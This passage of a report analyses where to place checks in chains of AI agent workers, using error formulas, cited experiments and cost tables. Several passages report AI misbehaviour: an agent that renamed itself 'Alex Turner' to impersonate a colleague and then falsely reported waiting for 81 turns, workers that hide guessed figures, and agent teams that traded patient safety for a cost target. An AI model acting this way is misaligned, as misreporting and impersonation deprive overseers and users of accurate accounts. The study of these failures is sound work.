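Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a chain in which the check at each stage can catch faults from any earlier stage. Let g be the probability that a worker introduces a new error, ρ the probability that the check catches an inherited fault, and m the share of jobs that arrive faulty. The share that leaves the stage faulty is

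g + (1 − g) × (1 − ρ) × m

The first term covers new errors. The second covers jobs that arrived faulty, got past the check and picked up no new error. A fault that the check catches counts as corrected. When g is 5%, the faulty share changes as follows.

| Stages | No checks | Checks that catch 80% of inherited faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 26.5% | 6.2% |
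| 20 | 64.2% | 6.2% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 6.2% |

The share stops changing when the same proportion is faulty before and after a stage. Setting the formula equal to m and solving gives

m = g ÷ (g + ρ − gρ)

which is 0.05/0.81, or 6.2%. Without checks, ρ is zero and the share tends to 100%. Even perfect checks would leave 5% of jobs faulty, because nothing checks the last worker's own errors.

The faulty share levels off because each check can catch faults that earlier checks missed. On the factory line with imperfect checks, each fault got only one inspection, so the faulty share would keep rising, from 6.4% after six stages to about 20% after 20 stages. Singh and Pawar found that faults become harder to detect as later workers build on them, so an AI chain may behave more like the factory line than the formula predicts.

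Faults that no check can recognise would also keep accumulating. If they made up a tenth of new errors, they would affect about 10% of jobs after 20 stages and 22% after 50, regardless of what happened to the other errors.

The 6.2% is not a reliable forecast for a real system. Anand and Singh tested the formula on simulated chains that followed its assumptions, which confirms the algebra but not whether those assumptions are realistic. They stress that their work provides no evidence about deployed systems, and that the results may not hold if workers share a model and make related mistakes.

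### Repairs by later workers

Multiplying stage yields assumes that every fault ruins the job, but some jobs recover without a formal check. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* tested this by inserting one fault at the first stage of a strict pipeline, where each later worker sees only its predecessor's output. Across four open models, performance fell to between 23% and 67% of its level without the fault.

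If later workers repaired 30% of faults in the example chain, about 79.5% of jobs would come out right instead of 73.5%. An engineer can measure the repair rate by planting known faults at each stage and counting the jobs that still end correctly. Comparing each worker's input with its output also reveals repairs the worker doesn't report, such as a corrected figure.

AI workers miss many chances to repair faults. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original fault typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample excludes runs that were rescued by a repair, so it can't be used to estimate how often workers repair faults.

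### Faults that go unreported

Some faults never enter the log because the worker doesn't report them. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the next 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

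In 69% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no agent, tool or check flagged a problem.

Suppose the second worker in the example chain can't open a file in 3% of jobs, guesses the missing figure wrongly and doesn't report it. If the engineer counts only reported problems, that worker's step error will appear to be 2% instead of 5%. The engineer may also blame the third worker if the wrong figure first causes visible trouble there. Grading each stage's output against a known answer avoids both mistakes. The controlling program can also record failed file requests itself, so the engineer doesn't have to rely on the worker to report them.

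## Where checks pay off in a chain of AI workers

An engineer who knows how often each worker goes wrong must then decide where to put the checks. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 favour different places: straight after the first worker, at the end of the chain, and at regular intervals along it. Their answers differ mainly because what happened to a fault after it occurred varied between the chains they studied.

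### Checking every handoff in a financial pipeline

Singh and Pawar used the chain of Researcher, Analyst, Writer and Reviewer that turned a false cost figure for Boeing into an approved report. They ran it on 140 questions about company filings and planted 346 false figures in the Researcher's output, two or three per question. A program created the false figures by changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

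They first measured how easy the false figures were to detect after each worker, using two detectors. GPT-4o, without access to the filings, judged whether a figure looked suspicious, and a program compared each number with reference values.

| Output examined | Detected by GPT-4o | Detected by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
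| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest drop came at the Analyst, which turns raw figures into growth rates and ratios. Some of this drop may be harmless, because workers leave figures out. In a later set of runs without checks, 60.7% of the planted figures were still in the final report. But a growth rate calculated from a false figure can stay in the report even when the figure is left out.

A better model detects more errors but still misses some plausible false numbers. On the Researcher's output, the best model tested, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 98% of the false percentages and 86% of the false dollar amounts. A cost figure that is 13% too high looks normal to anyone who hasn't seen the filing.

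The main experiment compared three versions of the chain, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The checks were programs that matched numbers against reference values. A check at a handoff marked the false figure and passed a correction to the next worker.

| | No checks | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
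| Internal consistency, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The first check alone caught 75.4% of the planted figures, and all three together caught 76.9%. The other two caught only five of the 85 figures that the first missed. Singh and Pawar multiply the three miss rates to predict that 10.6% of false figures will get past all three checks, and they attribute the higher measured rate of 16.2% to reformatted numbers. But the second check's detection rate appears to be calculated over all 346 figures, including those the first had already caught. If so, multiplying the rates treats the checks as independent, although they mostly missed the same figures.

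The later checks may still have helped get the corrections made. After the first check, 70.2% of the planted figures were still in the Analyst's output, so the Analyst must often have ignored the correction. After the second check, only 24.6% were in the Writer's output. Singh and Pawar didn't run the chain with only the first check, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would have occurred without the later checks.

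The design also favoured early checks. All the faults entered just after the Researcher, so the later checks had no new ones to find. The end check could flag a false figure, but no worker came after it to correct it, and even a perfect end check would have left about 60% of the false figures in place. We can therefore infer little from the result about an end check that can send the report back. Many real chains also lack the advantage of reference values.

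In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught a planted figure, the next worker removed it without putting in the right one, which left a gap in the report. These gaps lowered the consistency score because the scoring model didn't have the correct figures either, so it could score a fluent report built on a false number above an accurate report with a gap. The checks rejected a correct value only once in 266 interventions.

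### Where a fault does the most damage

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults at every position, not only the first, in more than 100 workflows that a language model had planned for reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks. These workflows could branch, so one worker might combine the outputs of several others.

The researchers changed a chosen worker's instructions, removed earlier context or replaced the worker's output with a faulty one. They mixed these faults in proportions taken from a study of real failures, with faulty outputs making up just over half. They then reran the rest of the workflow and measured how much the final accuracy fell.

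Over more than 15,000 runs, faults at the last worker did the most damage, followed by faults at the first. Faults in the middle did the least, because later workers often corrected them. No later worker can correct the last one, and a first worker that misreads the instructions can mislead all the others. Faults also did more damage at workers that combined many inputs, while the number of workers receiving the faulty worker's output made little difference.

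Ro and colleagues turned this into a rule for spending a limited budget on checks:

1. Check the last worker.
2. Check the first worker.
3. Check the others in order of how many inputs they combine, until the budget runs out.

With the same budget, this rule gave higher final accuracy than spacing the checks evenly or placing them at random. The complete system improved accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with no checks, but part of that gain came from choosing a suitable type of check for each worker. The workers used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might repair more faults or different ones.

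The rule also ranks workers by the damage a fault does, regardless of how often each worker produces one. Suppose a middle worker fails on 10% of jobs and 30% of its faults ruin the result, while the last worker fails on 2% and all its faults do. The middle worker then ruins three jobs in 100 and the last worker two. An engineer who has measured each worker's fault rate can multiply it by the share of faults that ruin the result and rank the workers by the product.

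On the example line, where later stages never repair anything, the rule does worse than even spacing. Given two perfect checks, the rule places them after stages 1 and 6, and each good unit costs 84.5. Even spacing places them after stages 3 and 6, which lowers the cost per good unit to 79.3.

### The best distance between checks

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a formula for evenly spaced checks. In their model, each step takes one model call and fails with probability p, and a perfect check takes c model calls. The check tests the result after every k steps. If any of those steps was wrong, the chain goes back to the last accepted result and repeats all k steps.

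This is the rework rule of the example line, so the cost of a segment is again its steps plus its check, divided by its yield:

(k + c) ÷ (1 − p)^k

Dividing by k gives the cost per step. If b stands for −ln(1 − p), which is slightly larger than p, the cost per step is

(1 + c/k) × e^(bk)

Lengthening the segment spreads the price of the check over more steps, so the first factor falls. It also makes a failure more likely and leaves more work to repeat, so the second factor rises. The logarithm of the cost, ln(1 + c/k) + bk, is lowest at the same k and is easier to work with. Its slope is b − c ÷ (k(k + c)). Setting the slope to zero gives k² + ck = c/b, and the positive solution is

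k* = (√(c² + 4c/b) − c) ÷ 2

On the example line, a check costs 4 and a stage costs 10, so c is 0.4. With a step error of 5%, b is 0.0513 and k* is 2.6. The best whole number is always one of the two on either side of k*. Here it is three, which matches the shortest-path calculation.

When the check and the step error rate are both small, k* is close to √(c/p). Cutting the workers' error rate to a quarter therefore only about doubles the best number of steps between checks.

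The formula assumes that a check costs the same however many steps it covers. This may be true of a program that tests a final number, but a model that has to read everything since the last check costs more when there is more to read. If the cost is proportional to the number of steps, Zhao and colleagues show that the chain should check every step. If the cost is a fixed v plus h for each step, the formula still works with c replaced by v ÷ (1 + h). On the example line, if a check costs 0.2 of a stage plus 0.1 for each stage it covers, the best distance between checks is 1.8 stages instead of 2.6.

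Adding imperfect checks that use little compute at each step can also help. In one of Zhao and colleagues' calculations, workers have a 5% error rate per step, and a perfect check on a whole segment takes two model calls. The imperfect check on each step takes 0.2 of a call, misses 1% of wrong results and rejects 5% of right ones.

| Plan for a chain of 1,020 steps | Cost per step, in model calls |
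|---|---|
| Perfect check every 5 steps | 1.81 |
| Two cheap checks at every step | 1.63 |
| One cheap check at every step, perfect check every 51 steps | 1.41 |

The cheap checks remove so many faults that the expensive one is rarely needed. Without it, each step needs a second cheap check to keep the whole chain's risk of failure below 5%.

Zhao and colleagues tested the spacing formula on GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 calculations in which each step multiplied the previous result by one number, added another and kept the last 16 digits. On a separate set of chains, they measured an error rate of 4.9% per step. At that rate, 45% of unchecked chains would be expected to succeed, and 51 out of 100 did. A yes-or-no check by the model cost 0.874 times as much as a normal call.

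With those numbers, the formula gives a distance of 3.8 steps. Before the main test, the researchers used their selection rule to choose a check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this plan failed once and used 25.2 model calls per chain, as they had forecast. It also used the fewest calls of any tested plan that met the target of at most 10% failures. According to the formula, checking every two steps would use about 7% more calls, and checking every eight would use about 11% more, so a moderate error in the distance does little harm.

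As predicted, the best distance between checks also increased with the number of model calls each check took. When a check took 1, 4 or 16 calls, the tested distance that used the fewest calls overall was 4, 8 or 16 steps, respectively.

The check in these tests was a program that made no mistakes. The numbers used in each step were public, so the program combined several steps into one calculation and got the right answer directly. It could also have done the job itself. Zhao and colleagues priced it as if a model had done the checking, but a model would also make mistakes. The tests are good evidence that the formula describes rework correctly, but weak evidence about how well real checks would perform.

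The error rate per step also varied sharply with the numbers in the calculation, although the formula uses a single rate. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the rate always stays between two limits, the expected cost stays between the costs at those limits.

In another of their experiments, a model did the checking. GPT-6 Astra worked through 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems, in which each problem needed the previous answer. It got the final answer right in 65 chains when it did everything in a single call, and in all 70 when it worked step by step with a model checking every step. The difference is small and could be due to chance.

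Sometimes the limit is a fixed number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) rather than a price. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a worker, a check and one retry that share a token budget. The check reduces failures only if a worker with part of the budget, followed by the check and retry, fails less often than a worker that spends the whole budget on the job.

### Why the answers differ

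The best place for a check depends on whether later workers repair faults, whether they hide them, and whether a rejection leads to rework.

| | Financial pipeline | *Sherlock*'s workflows | Arithmetic chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do later workers repair faults? | Seldom, though some figures drop out | Often, for faults in the middle | No |
| Do later workers hide faults? | Yes | Not measured | No, the program finds any wrong result |
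| What follows a rejection? | A correction for the next worker, or nothing at the end | Corrected output replaces the faulty one, and later work is redone if necessary | The segment is repeated |
| Best place for checks | After the first worker | The end, then the beginning | Regular intervals |

A check adds little at a stage if later workers repair most of that stage's faults. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in six types of workflow and compared each worker's input and output with and without the errors. They estimated how strongly each worker passed errors on, then combined the estimates to predict how much the final output would change. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that ignored the individual workers.

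Yu and colleagues also looked for the worker whose performance had declined most after subtracting the decline inherited from earlier workers. Giving that worker retrieved documents raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. The baseline had no retrieval at all, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right worker. The subtraction is still useful for placing checks, because the worker with the worst output may only be passing on an earlier worker's error.

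If a later worker hides a fault, the check has to come before that worker. A worker can hide a fault completely even when it does its own job perfectly. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied chains that turn a written problem into equations and then into code that solves them. In one example, a model had to maximise the flow of water through a network of reservoirs but left out the requirement that water entering an intermediate reservoir must also leave it. Code with this fault can run without an error and return an answer, so a check that looks only for crashes misses it.

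Their system has one model translate the equations back into words and another compare that description with the original problem. The system also checks whether the solution makes practical sense. It solved 64% of problems across five benchmarks, compared with 51% for an earlier system that debugged mainly when the code failed. Some of the improvement may come from the new system's better first drafts.

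What happens after a rejection matters as much as detecting the fault. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no response to a flagged problem removed the fault. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

A rejected job therefore has to go back to the stage that caused the fault. *VReAct* does this by pairing each check with one level of the work. If a single step fails its check, the system repeats that step. If the combined results fail, the job goes back to the planner, and if the final answer fails, the job goes back to the original request. If a level uses up its permitted attempts, the system gives no answer and reports which level failed.

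So far only a small pilot has tested this design, with 47 runs on multi-step questions and without the middle check. Two versions without checks answered none of ten questions, because every run hit a limit on steps or tokens. The version with checks and no planner answered eight and declined the other two. Simple programs made eight of the nine corrections. The checked versions also had safeguards against repeated actions, which may explain part of the improvement because the pilot didn't test them separately.

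### Making one worker responsible

Even a well-placed check may fail if every worker treats the final result as someone else's job. Human inspectors sometimes check less carefully when they know a colleague will look too, and AI workers can behave similarly. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that teams could be less faithful to the ethical standards their developers had trained them to follow.

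Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the cause and tried to fix it in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which to put first.

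A single agent did the task, and so did a team of one manager and eight programmers, with each programmer responsible for one part. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's gap on one task is a poor guide to its gap on another.

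Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Requiring a reviewer to approve each part before the programmer could finish it made little difference, whether the reviewer was a specialist, another programmer or the manager. This was true even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one programmer as safety lead, responsible for testing the complete program and allowed to change any part of it, helped more. This worked best when the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

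The next table shows the estimated gain in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team. The last column shows how much of that gain disappears once the analysis accounts for whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Change | Gain, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 | 84% |
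| Group chat | 13 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead seems to have helped mainly by making sure someone tested the complete program and acted on the result. Teams with the document tested no more often, so it probably made each programmer more cautious. On the news task, the same combination nearly closed the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, but testing and fixing explained the gap consistently only for Opus 4.7.

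All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model read the transcripts to decide who had tested or fixed what. The experiment also measured how agents balanced two conflicting goals, which is different from catching an ordinary mistake. Still, the reviewers' approval met both conditions for a real check, because it was compulsory and came from a separate agent. It was not enough, perhaps because each reviewer looked at one part at a time, while the safety lead was responsible for the whole.

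### Placing checks in a report-writing chain

These findings suggest a procedure for placing checks:

1. Plant faults at each stage and record how many ruin the final result. Multiply that share by the step error to see which stages cause the most escapes.
2. Test how well the available checks catch each stage's faults at later handoffs. Place a check before the point where detection drops.
3. Use the spacing formula to decide whether the remaining stretches need more checks.
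4. Decide which stage a rejected job goes back to, and test whether the rework actually removes the fault.
5. Make one worker responsible for the complete result, with the authority to send it back to any stage.

Suppose six workers turn a company's annual filing into a report for a client. The first extracts the figures, and the second calculates growth rates and ratios. The third finds the company's explanations for the main changes, the fourth drafts the report, the fifth edits it, and the sixth adds a summary. As in the example line, each worker costs 10 per job and has a step error of 5%, and an escape costs 300. To keep the calculation simple, we assume that later workers don't fix earlier workers' errors.

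Two kinds of check are available. A program can compare the figures with the filing and recalculate the ratios, but only while the numbers are still in a table. This check costs 1, catches 90% of the faults from the first two workers and rejects no good work. A model can read the finished report alongside the filing. This check costs 9 and rejects 5% of good reports. It catches 80% of the faults from the last four workers but only half of those from the first two, because by then the wrong figures are part of the prose.

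The third worker starts to turn numbers into explanations, so the program's check belongs after the second worker. The model's check costs 0.9 times as much as a worker's call, and the spacing formula gives 3.8 stages as the best distance between checks, so one model check at the end should cover the four remaining stages.

| Plan | Faulty reports delivered | Cost without escapes | Cost with escapes |
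|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 26.5% | 60.0 | 139.5 |
| Program's check after stage 2 only | 19.4% | 63.0 | 121.3 |
| Model's check at the end only | 9.7% | 89.2 | 118.3 |
| Both, with rejected reports going back to stage 3 | 5.6% | 84.0 | 100.8 |
| Both, with wrong figures going back to stage 1 | 5.0% | 83.9 | 99.0 |

If the chain could have only one check, it would work slightly better at the end than early on, even though the model misses half of the wrong figures at the end. Faults arise at all six stages, and an early check can't catch those that come later. If all the faults came from the first worker, as in Singh and Pawar's experiment, the early check would be much better.

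Adding the early check to the end check lowers the cost even before counting escapes, because the chain no longer repeats all six stages after every rejection. A third check, by the model after stage 4, would raise the total by about 8 and prevent almost no escapes, since the final check already covers the same work.

The last row of the table applies only if the final checker can recognise when the figures are wrong. If it can only accept or reject a report, repeated rejections are still evidence of a wrong figure. About 1% of reports reach stage 3 with a wrong figure, and repeating stages 3 to 6 can't correct it, so those reports are more likely than others to be rejected again. The chance that the figures are wrong rises to 3% after one rejection, 9% after two in a row and 23% after three, by which point it makes sense to start again from the filing.

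## What checks cost in a chain of AI workers

Adding a model check to the end of a report-writing chain with no other checks raises the cost of a report from 60 to 89.2, not counting escapes. Of that 29.2 increase, 9 is the price of the check, 16.2 comes from repeating work on faulty reports, and 4.0 comes from false rejects. The price is therefore less than a third of what the check costs to use, even before including delay, any effect on the workers, or people's time.

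### Putting the costs in one unit

Money is the easiest common unit. Suppose each unit of cost in the example is one cent, so a worker's call costs 10 cents and an escape costs $3.

| Cost | How to convert it to money | The check at the end of the report chain |
|---|---|---|
| Extra model calls | Text read and written, times the price | 9 cents per check |
| False rejects | Cost per report with them, minus cost without them | 4 cents per report |
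| Waiting | Extra minutes, times the cost of a minute's delay | 8 cents per report |
| Disturbance of the worker | Fall in the success rate, times the cost of a failure | 3 cents for each percentage point |
| Human attention | Minutes of review, times the hourly wage | None |

This estimate of the waiting cost is based on the assumptions that each worker takes a minute, the check takes half a minute and an hour's delay costs the client $2. The average report then takes 8.4 minutes instead of 6, because each rejected report goes through all six stages again. If nobody is waiting for the report, this cost is zero.

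The cost of the check itself depends on how much it has to read and write. The yes-or-no check that Zhao and colleagues tested cost 0.87 times as much as a worker's call. A check that also requires alternatives from the worker costs far more.

### Checking the steps of a coding agent

A coding agent works one action at a time, such as opening a file, editing it or running a test. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of checking these actions. They used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that grade the solutions. At each checked step, the agent proposed three possible actions, a model scored them, and the agent carried out the one with the highest score.

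Some versions did this at every step. In the selective version, a small model with 4 billion parameters scored the agent's first proposal and requested alternatives only if the score was low. The researchers trained this small model on about 30,000 actions scored by GPT-5.6. The results below are for the agent MiniMax-M2.7, with costs relative to a run without checks.

| Method | Steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost |
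|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 75.5% ± 1.4 | 1.00 |
| The agent checks its own steps | 100% | 75.3% ± 1.9 | 3.35 |
| An untrained small model checks | 100% | 76.4% ± 0.7 | 2.26 |
| The agent picks from three complete attempts | – | 75.9% ± 0.9 | 3.50 |
| The trained small model checks selectively | 3.4% | 77.2% ± 0.9 | 1.09 |

The researchers' cost formula shows why checking every step is so expensive. In their break-even example, reading makes up 80% of the cost of an unchecked run and writing 20%. Text that the agent has just read costs only a fifth as much to read again. If the agent checks a share c of its own steps, and the checks shorten the run by a share z, the formula reduces to

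(1 − z) × (1 + 1.92c)

Reading and writing the two extra proposals account for 0.72 of the 1.92, and scoring accounts for the other 1.20. Checking every step therefore breaks even only if it makes the run 66% shorter. The runs in which the agent checked every step were only 17% shorter. Checking 5% of steps would break even if it made the run 9% shorter.

Selective checking led to about nine more solved tasks out of 500. Each additional solved task took the equivalent of about five extra ordinary runs on average, compared with about 135 when the untrained small model was used at every step.

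The 1.7-point gain is not much larger than the spread in the results. Zou and colleagues also chose the score that triggered a check using 202 of the same tasks, which may have inflated the gain. A second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is a cleaner test because they didn't tune the trigger for it separately. Its success rate rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost, with spreads of 0.5 and 1.0 points. All four selective versions they tried beat the unchecked runs with both agents, so the gain is probably real but small.

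The estimate of 1.09 is probably too low, because Zou and colleagues left out the small model, which scored every first proposal. If each scoring counted as a tenth of one of the agent's steps, the total would be about 1.19, and each additional solved task would take about 11 runs. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark itself had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

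### Which steps to check

In a pilot, MiniMax-M2.7 checked its own actions during selected parts of each task, choosing from five proposals.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While fixing the code | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| While closing the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Each row comes from a single run through the 500 tasks, and checking only the closing steps got just three more tasks right than checking all steps, so the pilot can't show that it is more accurate. It did cost much less with no visible loss of accuracy, although the costs in the last two rows exclude the model that sorted the steps into phases. The result also fits the rule from *Sherlock* to check the last worker first.

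More checking can reduce success. On the 202 tasks used for tuning, the agent solved 68.5% without checks. One trained version solved 72.3% when it triggered checks at 0.5% of steps, but only 67.2% when it checked every step. Zou and colleagues suggest this happened because the small model had learned to compare very different actions from strong and weak models, but in use it had to compare proposals from one agent that often differed only slightly.

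### When the worker knows about the check

In another version of the pilot, the agent was told that a checker would choose among its proposals and was instructed to offer varied alternatives. It solved 70.2% of tasks with three proposals per step and 69.2% with five, compared with 75.5% without checks. The runs were shorter, but the agent's behaviour changed most at the point where it would normally move from exploring the code to fixing it. The experiment changed both the agent's information about the checker and its instructions, so it can't separate their effects.

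In the report-writing chain, a fall of 5.3 points would cost about 16 cents per report in extra failures, more than the price of a worker's call. When checks at every handoff left gaps in Singh and Pawar's reports, the reports also became less consistent. Counting the faults a check catches misses this kind of damage, so an engineer should compare the finished work with and without the check.

### More verdicts or more attempts

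On a fixed budget, checking each answer more thoroughly leaves fewer answers to choose from. With 16 model calls, a chain can produce eight answers with one verdict each, or one answer with nine verdicts.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared such choices using existing answers from Llama-3.1-70B and verdicts from eight model judges. The questions came from MATH-500, which contains mathematics problems, and GPQA, which contains difficult science questions. The next table shows how far each method fell below the best choice in hindsight, averaged over a range of budgets.

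| Method | Points lost on MATH-500 | Points lost on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine verdicts per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Choice based on a small labelled pilot | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Always using nine verdicts was worse than always using one on both sets. On MATH-500, the extra verdicts had almost no value because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, while a majority vote of nine verdicts accepted 95.5% and 53.4%, respectively.

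Extra verdicts make the accepted answers less accurate if they raise the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. In the pooled MATH-500 figures, the rate rose by 5.2% for wrong answers and 2.6% for right ones. On GPQA, it fell by a quarter for wrong answers and rose by 7% for right ones, so nine verdicts helped when the number of answers stayed the same, adding 3.3 points with 16 answers to choose from. With a fixed budget, though, extra verdicts leave room for fewer answers, and the gain has to make up for that.

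A check also needs another attempt to fall back on when it rejects the first. Iyengar examined a model that judged an older coding agent's proposed fixes. When the agent had only one attempt at each problem, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct fixes. That loss could be acceptable if a wrong fix did more harm than no fix, but the success rate doesn't measure that harm.

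### A few strong checkers or many weaker ones

In *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, Itkin (2026) studies where to place expensive, reliable correctors among cheap, unreliable agents. In the main model, agents form a network, and each repeatedly moves its answer towards the average of its neighbours' answers. Some agents have an unknown bias. A corrector pulls one agent's answer towards the truth, and a more expensive corrector pulls harder.

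Itkin proves that a corrector reduces the group's error less the later it is added. A fairly simple method therefore achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the largest error reduction possible on the same budget. It tries every starting set of up to three correctors, extends each set by repeatedly adding the corrector with the greatest error reduction per unit of cost, and keeps the best result.

Itkin proves that, in a network where every agent influences every other, the choice between buying a few strong correctors and many weaker ones depends on how strength rises with cost. If each extra dollar buys less strength than the last, it is best to spread the money evenly over all the agents. If strength rises sharply enough with cost, it is best to buy one strong corrector.

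The proofs assume that correctors always pull towards the truth and that agents keep influencing one another. Workers in a chain usually pass their output forward only once, so the results don't apply directly to a chain. On the example line with perfect checks, adding the most valuable check each time puts the first two after stages 3 and 6, which is the best plan with two checks. Adding a third check this way brings the cost to 81.0, while the best plan with three checks costs 79.8.

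The benefit of good placement also depends on the agents having little information of their own. In a group of 25 small models with no evidence to consult, about two correctors in the best-connected positions gave the group an even chance of reaching the truth, compared with about seven in random positions. In a related test where agents could consult full evidence, position made no difference.

### What AI checkers miss

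Itkin also measured how well models of different sizes recognise errors. Each model received some evidence and two answers, one right and one plausible but false. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the right answer an average probability of 86%. This rose to 94% at 1.7 billion parameters, then levelled off at about 95% for models up to 32 billion. On school-level mathematics, accuracy levelled off near 98%.

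Checking what a program would print was much harder. On the easier programs, accuracy rose from 49% at 1.7 billion parameters to 72% at 14 billion. On the harder programs, every model's accuracy was close to chance. A small checker may therefore be good enough for comparing a claim with a source, but checking code needs either a stronger model to read it or a program that runs it.

These tests are easier than most real checks, because the model is told that one of the two answers is wrong. A checker that sees a single report gets no such hint, so its miss rate could be much higher.

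Repeating a check does little if it makes the same mistake each time. When a 4-billion-parameter model answered 30 of Itkin's questions ten times each, it was right 89% of the time, but it gave the same answer all ten times to 23 of them. Using different models doesn't solve this. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong mathematics answers got past at least six of the eight judges.

A check may also become less reliable when the worker improves. Iyengar compared 17 models on a standard set of programming problems, using more thorough tests to identify wrong solutions. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. These models are old, but a better programmer's mistakes are probably still more likely to involve unusual cases that simple tests leave out. An engineer who replaces a worker should therefore measure the check's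 miss rate again.

Models can also be poor judges of their own work. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks its staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the group's standard for employees on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A worker that checks itself may therefore reject a correction that would have improved the result.

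### Human review as a station with limited capacity

A person can catch some of these mistakes but can't review everything. Anthropic ran into this limit in Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find security flaws in important software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* reported over 29,000 possible flaws from six months of scanning, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The models were producing nearly 5,000 a month, while the review process handled about 1,000.

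Each review takes skilled work. According to Anthropic, staff at one of six outside security firms reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and write a report. The report then goes to the software's maintainers, who have to fix the flaw. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November 2026.

| Status | Findings |
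|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Total in the public ledger | 7,349 |

Another 30,617 findings were not yet in the ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares these figures with those of 8 September. In just under two months, the total number of findings grew by 11,813 and the number marked fixed grew by 15.

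The ledger probably understates the fixes. VulnCheck, a security firm, had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work, about twice the number marked fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partner companies find and fix in their own products. Even so, flaws can't be fixed faster than people can review and repair them, no matter how fast the scanning is.

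Anthropic responded with a service that sends reports straight to projects that ask for them, without a human reviewing them first. This removes one queue but gives the maintainers more to review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle.

According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports by early November, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings people reviewed were real. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, and because curl is only one project.

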